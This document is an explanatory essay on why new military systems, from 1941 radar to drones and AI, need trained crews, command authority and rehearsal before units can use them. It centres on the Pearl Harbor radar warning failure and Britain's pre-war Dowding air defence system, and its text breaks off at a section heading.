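# Training and command staff for new military systems: historical cases and the fielding of AI

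## What operators and commanders need before they can use a new system

Fielding is the delivery of a military system to the units that will use it, after the system has been invented, tested and bought. To use the system, a unit also needs crews who know how to run it, a commander with the authority to direct it, people who can interpret its reports, and practice. These often take longer to develop than the equipment takes to arrive. Armed forces had this problem with radar in 1941, drones in the 1990s and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s.

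Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that preparing people to use military AI responsibly is a separate challenge from buying it, and that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing practices and training it needs. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis of Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an available AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The account comes from a single defence official, and the captain may well have been right to wait.

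### A drone over a bridge

A routine night drone mission illustrates most of the terms that matter here. Suppose an infantry brigade has an RQ-7 Shadow, a medium-sized surveillance drone, and wants to know whether trucks are crossing a bridge after dark.

**Tasking** means telling a system or its crew what to look for, where to go or what to attack, with the authority to do so. For example, someone on a brigade's staff tells a drone crew which bridge to watch, for how long, and what to report. A soldier without that authority can only request a flight. According to Steckler, a flight of this kind also needs an approved flight schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief, maintenance inspections and preflight checks.

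Once the drone is in the air, automation does much of the flying. The operator watches the instruments and the picture, changes the route when necessary and takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers call monitoring an automated system and stepping in when needed **supervisory control**. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has remote staff who do something similar when a car meets a situation it cannot handle. The work is physically lighter than flying by hand, but the operator must notice a fault after hours in which nothing happened.

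A drone operator sees four trucks on a bridge and reports them to the **battle staff**, the people around a commander who receive reports, identify contacts and pass on orders. The staff have to find out whether a friendly convoy is on that road, tell the commander, and pass any order to a patrol or a gun battery. Without a battle staff, the operator could still find the trucks with the drone, but nobody would act on the report.

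The crew's first lessons on the Shadow were **new equipment training**, the initial instruction a unit receives when a system arrives. It covers operation and maintenance, and the organisation that developed or bought the system is responsible for it (Dennis and Baker, *Leader's Guide to Equipment Fielding*, 2025). Knowing how to operate the drone is only part of what the brigade needs. US planners track the rest with a checklist called **DOTMLPF-P**, after the initials of its headings.

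| Heading | Plain meaning | For the drone over the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | How the force fights | When to send a drone and when a patrol |
| Organisation | How the force groups people and equipment | Whether the drone belongs to the infantry or to an aviation unit |
| Training | How people prepare, singly and together | Operator courses, and exercises with the staff |
| Materiel | Equipment, spares and supplies | The aircraft, its launcher and its fuel |
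| Leadership and education | How leaders learn to lead | Commanders who know what the drone can and cannot see |
| Personnel | Qualified people | Enough operators and mechanics |
| Facilities | Bases and buildings | A launch site and a workshop |
| Policy | Standing rules, such as the US directive on autonomous weapons | Who may approve an attack |

Equipment is one of the eight headings. Their plain meanings are based on the U.S. Army War College's *DOTMLPF* and, for doctrine, on the official definition reproduced in Soldier Systems Daily's *DOTMLPF*. The War College says that the order of the letters is deliberate and that senior leaders approve a new force design only after planners have dealt with every shortfall.

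How useful a system is can depend on which units operate it. The Shadow drone spent years with infantry brigades before the Army moved it to aviation units to work with Apache attack helicopters. A former operator told Steckler that the infantry saw the drone as a "valued asset", while the aviators saw it as "just a liability". The Shadow also took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle, so organising the units better would not have made the pairing work.

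### Four conditions for use

DOTMLPF-P is a tool for planning a whole force. For judging whether one unit could have used one system on a particular day, a shorter list is more practical:

1. The unit has enough trained operators for every shift.
2. Someone on duty has the authority to task the system and to act on its output.
3. Communications work, and the people reading the output have the data to tell friend from enemy.
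4. Operators and staff have rehearsed their procedures together.

Training alone can delay a system that is otherwise ready. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and experienced Ukrainian fighter pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. According to Steckler, Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

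How quickly a system can be used depends partly on who must authorize its use. Pilots who needed clearance to fire reported waits of about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The rules of engagement explain more of that difference than the aircraft do. A long wait is not necessarily a defect, since the people giving clearance may be checking for civilians. But a commander who plans on a five-minute wait cannot use the aircraft as planned if clearance takes an hour.

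Communications and identification data are easy to overlook because someone else is usually responsible for them. A drone crew needs a radio frequency that friendly forces will not jam and airspace that friendly artillery is not firing through. The battle staff needs to know where its own side's vehicles and aircraft are. Steckler reports that friendly fire and frequency interference are both common on the crowded front line in Ukraine.

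Of these conditions, rehearsal is the least visible in written records. A unit that has not rehearsed may have operators, an authorised commander and working radios, and still find during its first real alert that nobody knows whom to call.

A missing condition does not by itself explain a failure. The equipment may have been poor, as with the Shadow beside the Apache, or the enemy may have done something that no crew could have countered. The useful test is whether the same equipment would probably have produced a different result if the condition had been met.

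### How many people one post takes

A unit needs more operators than most people guess. Filling one post around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours, the post needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people.

People also go on leave and attend courses. If these take up 15 per cent of their time, a 40-hour week yields 34 hours at the post, and 168 ÷ 34 = 4.94, or about five people. The general rule is:

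people per post = hours to cover ÷ (weekly hours per person × share of those hours spent at the post)

Prison administrators use the same method. A staffing workbook from the National Institute of Corrections, a US government agency, converts the hours an employee actually works in a year into a "shift relief factor". Soon's *How many people does your coverage actually take?*, a commercial source, gives a rough estimate of five to six people to cover one post around the clock, allowing for holidays, leave and sickness, but only 4.47 in the United States. The US figure implies that about 6 per cent of working time is lost. A military unit that also has to release people for training should expect to lose more.

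The number of people needed depends on the length of the working week. At 60 hours a week, with the same 15 per cent away, it takes 3.3 people to fill the post around the clock. Commanders usually cope with a shortage by lengthening hours, which can work for a while but tires people. If only three people are qualified and they keep to 40 hours, they cover 102 of the 168 hours in a week, or about fourteen and a half hours a day. The post is then left empty at night or filled by someone unqualified.

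Most systems need more than one post. A drone with a pilot and a sensor operator needs about ten people to fill those two posts. The officer who tasks the drone and decides what to do about its reports is a third post, which brings the total to about fifteen. Planners can easily count only the people who operate the drone and forget the officer with authority over it. If they do, nobody can act on the reports from a night flight until morning.

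Units must also keep training replacements. US Army operators of the larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions, according to Steckler. If a unit needs ten operators and each stays for three years after qualifying, it needs three or four new operators every year, so three or four are always in training. To be ready when the first aircraft arrives, the original ten must start training at least a year earlier.

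### The normal sequence, and the urgent one

The US Army tries to have people and equipment arrive at the same time. Dennis and Baker, writing for the Center for Army Lessons Learned in January 2025, describe a cycle in which active-duty units pass through three phases of eight months each. In the modernisation phase, a unit hands in old equipment, receives new equipment and learns to operate it. In the training phase, it progresses from training individual soldiers to large exercises. It is available for operations only in the mission phase. Commanders can ask for a "stop-move", a freeze on transfers, so that soldiers trained on the new equipment are still in the unit when it needs them.

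The Army also separates learning to run a system from learning to fight with it. Doctrine and tactics training teaches commanders, leaders and staff, as well as operators, how to employ the system and how it works with other systems, so this is the training that would prepare a battle staff. Dennis and Baker write that it "ideally" comes before new equipment training, and that a unit's need for it depends on whether the system significantly changes how the unit fights and whether the unit needs help employing it. Planners can therefore most easily decide to skip the training that the staff most depends on. Dennis and Baker relied on the 2017 edition of the Army's training regulation, and the details may have changed since. U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025) announced a new edition for June 2025, cut from over 250 pages to fewer than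 100.

Much of the coordination is routine. At Fort Stewart in Georgia, the 3rd Infantry Division set up a team of staff planners to manage the arrival of new equipment. One brigade was due to receive the Joint Assault Bridge, an armoured vehicle that lays a bridge for tanks. The planners noticed that the brigade had already given up its old launchers and so had not exercised its old bridges for months. They had a launcher shipped in so that the brigade could exercise the bridges before the new vehicles came. Dennis and Baker suggest that faults in the bridges might otherwise have been found only during the handover.

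Urgent fielding leaves less room for such care. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) gave the armed forces separate deliberate, urgent and emergent routes for stating what they needed, though the Pentagon has since abolished the JCIDS process. A fast route saves time on paperwork and contracts but does not make people learn faster. Equipment that arrives outside the normal schedule may reach a unit that is already in its training phase or about to deploy. The unit will still train its operators, because nobody can start the machine without that training, but it will probably drop the staff's instruction and the joint rehearsals.

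In Ukraine, training a drone pilot can now take much longer than approving a new drone. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. Soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective with a small first-person-view drone, which is steered using live video from its camera.

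The American Replicator programme began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by its deadline of August 2025. Steckler adds that it brought no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Programmes that start urgently can also deliver late. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 after an urgent request from the field, and it flew a year later. Development and testing then continued until 2019, a delay that operator training could not have prevented, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

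### Why armed forces adopt new systems slowly

Political scientists have tried to explain why some armed forces use new technology better than others. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that adopting a major innovation takes both money and the organisational capacity to change recruiting, training or operations. His standard example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy was committed to the battleship and at first valued carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for battleship guns. The United States and Japan saw carriers as a striking force in their own right. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI and expected battle-management software to require new specialties and new paths to promotion. Organisational capacity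 is hard to measure, though. Critics in H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, objected that he had measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age when size would have been a better measure.

Jeffrey Ding emphasizes diffusion, the spread of a technology to the people who could use it. In a passage quoted in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter". *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the historical case. Factories gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor; the large gains came after they rearranged the plant so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces likewise took decades to absorb electricity, and did best where civilian industry could supply the skills. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the industrial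 base to take full advantage of electrification. Because this argument concerns whole countries over decades, it can help explain why a force has too few people with the right skills, but not why a particular post was empty at a particular time.

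## The Hawaii radar warning system, 1941

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, a US Army radar crew at Opana, near the northern tip of the Hawaiian island of Oahu, detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to bomb the US fleet in Pearl Harbor. The crew telephoned the Army's information centre at Fort Shafter, also on Oahu, where almost every post was empty, and the only officer there told them not to worry. *Opana Radar Site*, the National Park Service's national landmark nomination for the site, blames a "failure of organization" more than the technology. This explains the lost warning well, but it explains the disaster less convincingly, because the Army also had no fighters ready to take off.

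### How an information centre works

Radar in 1941 gave the distance and direction of an aircraft but not its nationality. Staff had to work that out by elimination in an **information centre**, a room where they plotted radar reports, compared them with known friendly movements and turned them into orders. Hawaii had copied this method from Britain, at least in theory. *Hawaiian Air Force*, a chapter from a history of the attack, describes the steps. *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist*, given to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 inquiry by the fighter officer who had been organising the centre, explains who had to be in the room.

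1. A radar crew measures the distance and direction of an echo and telephones the figures to the centre. Ships, reconnaissance aircraft and outlying islands may send reports too.
2. Plotters mark each position on a large table map. A row of marks shows where the aircraft are heading and how fast.
3. Liaison officers from the organisations that fly or shoot in the area compare the track with the flights they know about.
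4. If nobody recognises the track, the officer in charge treats it as unknown and orders fighters to take off.
5. A controller guides the fighters towards the track and tells the anti-aircraft officer when to release an area from gunfire.

In Bergquist's plan, the controller was also the officer in charge, and he relied on the people around him to identify aircraft. Without a Navy representative at the table, the staff could not rule out that a strange track was a Navy patrol. On weekday mornings the Opana crew usually saw several kinds of friendly traffic: a patrol, practice flights and the Clipper, a civilian flying boat, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*. Lockard, a private in 1941, operated the Opana radar on the morning of the attack.

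By Bergquist's account, this is how the posts stood in early December:

| Post | Purpose | State before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs the room and directs the fighters | Three trained men |
| Pursuit officer | Helps the controller with the fighters | Pilots learning by turns |
| Anti-aircraft liaison | Links the guns and their lookouts to the centre | Fairly well trained |
| Navy liaison | Identifies naval aircraft | Nobody |
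| Bomber command liaison | Identifies Army bombers | Nobody |
| Department headquarters liaison | Speaks for the Army command in Hawaii | Nobody |
| Civil defence liaison | Speaks for the civilian authorities | Nobody |

### Fort Shafter in the autumn of 1941

The first radar sets reached Hawaii in July or August 1941. By December the Army had six mobile sets working on Oahu, according to the National Park Service, though Lockard remembered seven. The larger plan included fixed stations on high ground, but none was ready, partly because Park Service officials had opposed any structure that would spoil the view on the agency's land, as Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* recounts.

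Lockard never attended a radar school. Three or four men who understood the equipment taught the others by working with them. Bergquist nonetheless judged the operators and plotters "fairly well trained", and their performance on 7 December supports his judgment.

The centre was short of officers. Bergquist named three people who could act as controller: himself, Major Tindal and Commander William Taylor. Taylor, a naval officer who had led a fighter squadron in the Royal Air Force, told the Navy's Hart Inquiry (1944) that the fleet had lent him to the Army as an adviser. He did not represent the Navy at the centre, so his presence did not fill the Navy's post.

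In March the Army had sent Bergquist to an air defence school at Mitchel Field, on the US mainland. He returned in April, spent two weeks writing a report on what Hawaii needed, handed it in and never saw it again. During manoeuvres in May he set up a fighter control room in one hour. He then built a small information centre in a basement at Wheeler Field, the main fighter base, without real authority to do so. In one account, when he requested headsets, Air Force headquarters in Hawaii asked what right he had to set up a centre. *Hawaiian Air Force* says the Quartermaster Corps, the Army's supply branch, refused the request because it believed that only the Signal Corps could ask for such equipment. In both accounts the equipment was held up because nobody had settled whose project it was.

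The purpose-built centre at Fort Shafter opened for practice in November 1941, and the Navy tested it on the 12th. A carrier 80 miles offshore launched a simulated strike. The radars picked up the aircraft easily, the staff quickly identified them as hostile, and fighters were in the air within six minutes. They met the attackers 30 miles from the island.

That result should be discounted somewhat. *Hawaiian Air Force* explains that in the 1941 exercises, either the director knew beforehand where the attack would come from or the other services sent liaison officers for the occasion. The fighters were also armed and waiting. Still, the exercise shows that the radars, telephones and plotting table could do the job when the necessary people were present. The same chapter says that the centre was fully working again during a week-long exercise that ended on 6 December. When the attack came the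 next day, a Sunday, the troops had packed away their ammunition and their commanders had told them to report for work on Monday.

### Who controlled the radars, and for how many hours

The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, was to install the radar sets, train the crews and then hand the network over to the air arm. Bergquist's fighter headquarters wanted to take over the stations at once and set them up itself. Lieutenant General Walter Short's Hawaiian Department, which commanded all Army forces in the islands, sided with the Signal Corps. Bergquist told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that this caused a delay of perhaps a month, though he gave the figure only when a general pressed him for one.

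The quarrel probably did less harm at working level than it might appear. Bergquist denied that the divided control caused confusion, and he praised Captain Wilfred Tetley, the Signal Corps officer who ran the radars. His harder problem was persuading other organisations to accept a controller's orders. In a working centre, a fighter officer could have controlled the Army's and Navy's anti-aircraft guns and the commercial radio stations, and every aircraft commander would have had to keep him informed of movements. When Bergquist asked for liaison officers, one general routinely replied that they "couldn't be spared". On 5 November the Department issued a procedure stating that there would be an interceptor command, the headquarters meant to run all this. A member of the Board thought the document had misled the Navy into believing the command already existed. The Army did not formally activate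 it until 17 December.

Department headquarters also ordered the radars to operate from 4 to 7 in the morning. The crews were not sure why. George Elliott, the second man at Opana, told Congress that he took the early shift to be mainly practice (Joint Committee, *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr.*). He believed that the same hours applied every day, whereas Lockard said that they applied on Sundays and holidays and that weekday work began at seven. Elliott's memory is hard to reconcile with the centre having been in full operation throughout the preceding week.

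The order covered the radar stations but did not provide for an officer at the centre. Bergquist saw no point in collecting reports that nobody would use, so he put a fighter pilot there each morning from 4 to 8. He chose pilots who needed to learn the system. He could have used controllers instead, since a daily three-hour watch would have taken three men seven hours each per week. A shortage of trained people therefore does not explain why no controller was on duty. Bergquist regarded the early shift as training, and he admitted that he had commented on the operating hours only from a training point of view.

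Bergquist wanted the system to operate continuously. On 24 November he met Taylor, Tetley and officers from the Navy's patrol force and the Army's signal office, and they agreed to seek 24-hour operation as soon as possible. Each representative was to ask his own organisation for liaison officers. They made these requests orally, and Bergquist could recall nothing in writing. He had received no liaison officers by 7 December.

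### The morning of 7 December

Lockard and Elliott had been alone at Opana since noon on Saturday. They switched on the radar at about 4 a.m. on Sunday. The plotters took their places at Fort Shafter, and Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, arrived for his watch. Little appeared on the plotting table until about 6:10, when a few plots showed aircraft around the islands. The plotters left for breakfast at 7.

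Opana should have closed as well. But the truck that was to take the two men to breakfast had not come, and Lockard let Elliott practise. At 7:02 an echo appeared at 136 miles, almost due north. It was the largest Lockard had ever seen, and at first he suspected a fault in the set.

Elliott wanted to report it. Lockard objected that their shift was over and agreed only after seven or eight minutes, by Elliott's estimate. Elliott tried the direct line to the plotting table, got no answer, and rang the switchboard. Private Joseph McDonald answered and said that nobody was around and that he did not know what to do. McDonald left his post, against regulations, and found Tyler. Two or three minutes later Tyler was on the telephone with Lockard, who gave him the distance, direction and apparent size of the formation.

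Tyler thought for a moment, then replied, "Well, don't worry about it," according to the *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler* before the Roberts Commission, the first official investigation of the attack. Lockard remembered the reply as something like "O. K.", and Elliott heard from Lockard that they were to forget it.

The witnesses disagree about the time of this conversation. Elliott's estimates put it at about 7:12, while Tyler said about 7:20. Lockard thought they had first called when the aircraft were at 132 miles, which would be only a minute or two after the detection. The formation covered about 116 miles between 7:02 and 7:40, or roughly three miles a minute, so on Elliott's or Tyler's timing it was still 80 to 105 miles from Opana when Tyler answered.

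The two privates kept plotting until about 7:40, when they lost the echo in reflections from the mountains some 20 miles out. They left for breakfast at about 7:45, taking their log with them because they were proud of the range. The first bombers attacked Pearl Harbor by 7:55, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's chronology. Tyler heard the noise, went outside and took it for Navy bombing practice. Shortly after eight, a sergeant at Wheeler Field telephoned to say the field was under attack, and Tyler had the plotters recalled. Tindal, the first trained controller to arrive, took charge at about 8:15 or 8:20, more than an hour after the detection.

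### What Tyler knew

Accounts differ on how much training Tyler had. He told the Roberts Commission that he had walked through the centre, heard an explanation of it and served there once before, on the previous Wednesday afternoon. Asked whether he had been acting as controller or pursuit officer, he said he did not know what his duties were. Daniel Martinez, the Park Service's chief historian at Pearl Harbor, says in Awesome Stories' *Kermit Tyler* that Tyler was "never trained for that job". But Bergquist, who had run an air defence school in October, thought Tyler had attended it, though he could not be certain.

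Some later descriptions give Tyler more authority than he had. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* calls him the officer in charge of the centre, which is true only in the sense that no other officer was there. The Army Board went further and, in a passage quoted by Time, held that Tyler had assumed authority and with it the responsibility. That view is hard to reconcile with what the Board heard from Bergquist. Bergquist had sent Tyler there to learn and could not remember telling him to call if anything came up. He had only had that "in the back of my mind". Tyler can fairly be criticised for not telephoning a senior officer about a report of many aircraft, but not for failing to run a system he had no power to run.

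Tyler also had a reason for his answer. On his way to work in the small hours, he had heard a local radio station broadcasting and took this to mean that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland and steering by its signal. He swore that he only suspected this and that nobody had told him of the flight, but Martinez says Tyler knew the bombers were due at about eight. B-17s were in fact on the way, so a better-trained man might have made the same mistake.

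Even a bomber liaison officer might have made the same mistake, although he should have known how many aircraft to expect and could have asked why the echo was so large. A Navy officer could have told the staff where the carriers were. ibiblio's *The Myths of Pearl Harbor* places the *Enterprise* about 200 miles west of the harbour that morning and the *Lexington* 400 miles west. With that information, the staff could have ruled out both carriers as the source of a large formation in the north.

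### How quickly the staff arrived after the attack

The strongest evidence about staffing comes from the week after the attack. Bergquist told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that he then "just had to snap my fingers" to get what he wanted. The missing officers arrived within a day or two, and the centre had them trained and working to a roster in about a week. Before the attack, their commanders had thought other work more important. If the conference of 24 November had produced results as quickly, the centre could have been fully staffed by the first days of December.

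The centre and the radars now ran around the clock in three shifts. Lockard told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that each group at Opana spent four hours at the screen, four on guard and four off. Each man therefore spent 56 hours a week at the screen and another 56 on guard. Soon after the attack, Bergquist told the Roberts Commission that there were enough people for 24-hour operation, which was true only because they worked exhausting hours. He later recalled that trained operators were so few, and their hours so long, that some were "ruining their eyes".

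### Other explanations

The weaknesses of the equipment explain little about 7 December. Bergquist conceded that the Army had not calibrated all the sets and that the network had blind sectors, including one to the east of Oahu. But the Japanese came from the north, and Opana detected them at 136 miles. Bergquist also said that the petrol engines that powered the sets could not withstand continuous running, and in earlier testimony he had called them the main failure. This seriously hindered 24-hour operation, though he estimated that some stations could have kept working while others broke down. According to Lockard, however, Opana was running on commercial electricity that morning.

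General Short's sabotage alert matters much more. *Hawaiian Air Force* describes three levels of alert. Alert One, in force on 7 December, guarded against sabotage by Oahu's large Japanese population. Soldiers boxed most of the anti-aircraft ammunition and stored it far from the guns. At Wheeler Field, mechanics parked the aircraft close together so that fewer men could guard them. They also took the machine-gun ammunition out of the fighters, removed it from its belts and put it in a hangar, which the attackers then hit.

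The alert helps to explain why the centre was empty and the fighters were unarmed. Under Short's plan the Army would activate the warning centre only at Alert Two, after it had been told that an air attack was coming, so the first warning had to come from another source. Long-range patrols could have supplied it, but Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, was saving most of his flying boats for use with the fleet in wartime. The few on patrol that morning were searching to the south.

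The empty posts, short hours and unarmed fighters all stemmed from a belief that an air attack was unlikely, so it is misleading to treat staffing as a separate, competing cause. Kimmel told the Army Board that he had had no reason to expect an air attack. Major General Frederick Martin, the air commander, said that he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than Short did. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Board's report, contrasts such statements with the commanders' own estimate, which had ranked air attack first among the threats to Hawaii. Bergquist blamed headquarters' lack of "education" about what air defence could do, and Taylor had met the same indifference among naval aviation officers in Washington. Dorn (1995) concluded in a later Pentagon review, *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short*, that the blame should be "broadly shared" instead of resting on the two commanders alone.

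### Whether a correct report would have changed the result

If Tyler had recognised the danger and nothing else had been different, the most he could have done was telephone Bergquist, who was still in bed at 7:55. *Hawaiian Air Force* concludes that such a call would probably not have helped, because no fighters were on alert. That seems right as far as interception goes. The first bombs fell some 35 to 43 minutes after Tyler spoke with Lockard, and the pilots and mechanics would have needed that time to get out of bed, find the ammunition and load it.

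The fleet might have gained more, since sailors could have manned their guns and closed watertight doors in that time. But the Navy would first have had to receive the warning and believe it. More than an hour before the air attack, the destroyer *Ward* reported that it had attacked a submarine outside the harbour. The Navy asked for confirmation in code, and bombs were falling before the reply was ready, according to ibiblio. A naval officer at Fort Shafter who knew of both the submarine and the radar contact would have had a much stronger case than anyone who knew of only one, though he might still have run out of time.

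With a fully staffed centre and armed fighters, as on 12 November, the Army could have fought the raid on its way in. It had 75 serviceable fighters, 55 P-40s and 20 older P-36s, against about 350 Japanese aircraft in two waves. *Hawaiian Air Force* claims that the Hawaiian Department had the means to stop the attack or inflict heavy losses on it. It is easier to believe that the Army could have inflicted heavy losses than that it could have stopped the attack. It needed both the centre and ready fighters, because the centre alone could have done little more than give a warning, and the fighters would not have known where to go without it.

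The empty Navy post also delayed the Navy in learning where the Japanese aircraft had gone. The radars tracked them flying back north towards their carriers, but the first Army reconnaissance aircraft to take off searched to the south. The Army did not give the Navy the radar track until 8 December, though a liaison officer could have passed it on within minutes. The delay may have been lucky. The *Enterprise* and the *Lexington* would have been sailing against six Japanese carriers, and ibiblio suggests that the delay quite possibly saved them.

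## How Britain and the US Navy built command centres for radar, 1936–1943

Hawaii's information centre followed a method that Britain began rehearsing in August 1936, before it had a chain of radar stations. The US Navy, by contrast, had excellent surface-search radar on some ships by the autumn of 1942 but still had no settled way of getting the radar picture to the person giving the orders. Twice in five weeks, an American admiral fought a night battle from a flagship that lacked the best radar.

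### The Biggin Hill trials

Henry Tizard, who chaired the British government's scientific committee on air defence, wanted to know how quickly fighters could intercept a bomber if ground staff learned its rough position when it was ten minutes from the coast. He took the question to the Air Ministry on 13 July 1936. Sholto Douglas, the officer responsible for RAF training, arranged the aircraft and funds, and flying began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. Campbell reconstructs the trials from official correspondence in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. She is Douglas's daughter and thinks historians have given Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, too much credit, but her figures for the trials do not depend on that argument.

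The trials used no radar until April 1937. RAF aircraft played the enemy, at first flying a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, so the staff in the operations room had roughly the information a perfect radar would have provided. The staff also came to need radio direction finding, in which ground stations take bearings on an aircraft's own transmissions and plot where the bearings cross.

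A controller has to send the fighter to where the bomber will be. If both fly at the same speed there is a simple method, usually credited to Tizard. Draw a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber and measure the angle between that line and the bomber's course. Then send the fighter off at the same angle, on the same side of the line. The line and the two courses form an isosceles triangle, and the aircraft meet at its tip:

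time to meeting = distance apart ÷ (2 × speed × cosine of the angle)

If the aircraft are 40 miles apart, each flies 4 miles a minute, and the angle is 60 degrees, they meet after 10 minutes. But if the bomber turns by 10 degrees at the start and nobody on the ground notices, it will end up about 7 miles from the meeting place. If the staff notice after two minutes, it will have strayed less than a mile and a half, and the controller can still correct the fighter's course.

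Two navigation officers worked out the fighters' course. Someone soon suggested giving them a machine to calculate it, but the RAF officers decided that a practised eye or dead reckoning (estimating a position from the last known one, the course, the speed and the time elapsed) worked best. The fighters intercepted bombers flying a straight course on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers began changing course at will, the officers had to keep working out new courses, and some interceptions failed. As the controllers and pilots improved, the bombers were also allowed to change height, and finally speed. By April 1937 the controllers had brought fighters within three miles of a bomber free to change all three on 17 of 20 runs.

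That is a looser standard than interception. A pilot three miles away can probably see a bomber on a clear day, but not at night or in cloud. In April 1937 there was still some reluctance to try night interceptions, and Britain had no good defence against night bombing when the Blitz began in September 1940.

The aircraft were a problem too. The Westland Wallaces that stood in for bombers were too slow, but the fighters could not catch real ones. In the RAF's 1937 exercises, according to an official air force history published by the Government of Canada, a Canadian exchange pilot could only watch the new Blenheim bombers disappear into the distance. Better control could not have closed that gap, so Fighter Command also needed Hurricanes and Spitfires.

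As in Hawaii, headquarters quarrelled over who was in charge. Dowding complained in July 1936 that the Air Ministry had told him too little. He complained again in December 1937, after learning of the next programme by chance, and the Ministry replied that the station commander at Biggin Hill had written it. The trials continued regardless, because Douglas had authorised them for as long as necessary, even into 1937. The RAF history that Campbell quotes also cites their "freedom from undue guidance from higher authority" as an advantage. The squadron and station officers who would have to use the method worked it out themselves. Their pilots learned to fly accurately and came to trust that someone on the ground knew where they were and could bring them home in bad weather.

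### From the trials to the Dowding system

*Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) traces the method used in Britain's radar command centres to the First World War. Major General Edward Ashmore, who ran London's air defences from 1917, already had gridded maps, counters and a timed reporting procedure. The article also cites a note on how to plot radar reports, dated September 1935, the year British scientists first showed that radar was possible.

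Real radar reports were messier than those simulated at Biggin Hill. Several stations could report one formation in slightly different places, and the plots went in all directions. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, a group at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, began working on this problem in 1937. With the RAF, the group developed the **filter room**, whose staff compared reports from neighbouring stations, removed false tracks and straightened out the rest before anyone used them to direct fighters. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, the RAF started moving the room to Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters north-west of London. Experienced people from Bawdsey had it working by 8 November, about six weeks later.

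The whole arrangement is now known as the Dowding system. The historian Derek Wood described its workings in a talk printed by Probert and Cox (1991), in *The Battle Re-Thought*. Each level had its own decision to make:

| Level | Job in a daylight raid |
|---|---|
| Filter room | Turns radar reports into one clean track and gives the raid a number |
| Fighter Command operations room | Watches the whole country |
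| Group operations room | Decides which sectors send up squadrons |
| Sector operations room | Steers the fighters by radio |
| Leader in the air | Takes over when he sees the enemy, until the fighters turn for home |

Radar faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps, about 30,000 people with binoculars and telephones, tracked raids inland once they had crossed the coast. Everyone used the same map grid and plotting procedure. Guns, balloons, observers and fighters all came under Dowding, so, unlike Bergquist in Hawaii, he did not have to ask other services for liaison officers. Wood says staff practised the plotting day and night and had removed most of the faults by July 1940.

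### The Battle of Barking Creek

One fault became apparent on the fourth day of the war. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) uses squadron records and recently released files to correct the popular account.

At about 6:15 a.m. on 6 September 1939, a searchlight crew on Mersea Island, off the Essex coast, heard an aircraft above thick fog. Dowding said in 1954 that it had been a Dutch civilian aircraft. The local fighter headquarters sent up twelve Hurricanes at 6:30. The radar station at Canewdon, also in Essex, was supposed to block echoes from behind it, so that its operators would see only aircraft over the sea. The block had failed, so the Hurricanes, which were inland, appeared on the screen as a raid coming from the east. Controllers sent up more fighters to meet it, and these appeared as more raiders. Eventually 116 aircraft were in the air.

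Spitfires of 74 Squadron then met Hurricanes of 56 Squadron. On an order from Flight Lieutenant Adolph Malan, two Spitfire pilots attacked a pair of Hurricanes trailing the rest. They killed Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war, and forced the other pilot to crash-land. A court martial acquitted both attackers.

Malan testified that he had called off the attack by radio. His pilots heard no such order, and their lawyer called him a liar. Black suggests the cause was pip-squeak, a device that let ground stations locate friendly fighters by taking over an aircraft's radio for fourteen seconds in every minute. Black thinks it "highly likely" that the device blocked Malan's message if his aircraft carried one. That seems too strong, because a three-second call made at a random moment would overlap with the fourteen seconds only about 28 per cent of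 the time. Pip-squeak could explain why the pilots heard no order, but nobody has shown that it did.

The staff at Barking Creek made matters worse by following their procedure, because each correct response to a false track produced another false track. Three years of rehearsal had produced operators, controllers and telephone lines, but no reliable way to tell friend from enemy. The RAF had developed a radio device to identify its own aircraft on radar, but was badly behind schedule in fitting it. The fault at Canewdon should have been repaired earlier in 1939, and nobody found it until a week after the shooting.

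Another failure followed on 16 October, when German bombers attacked warships in the Firth of Forth and the local gun operations room received no warning until some of its guns were already firing. But the Luftwaffe did not attack Britain in strength until the following summer, so the RAF had about ten months to fix such problems.

### How well the system worked in 1940

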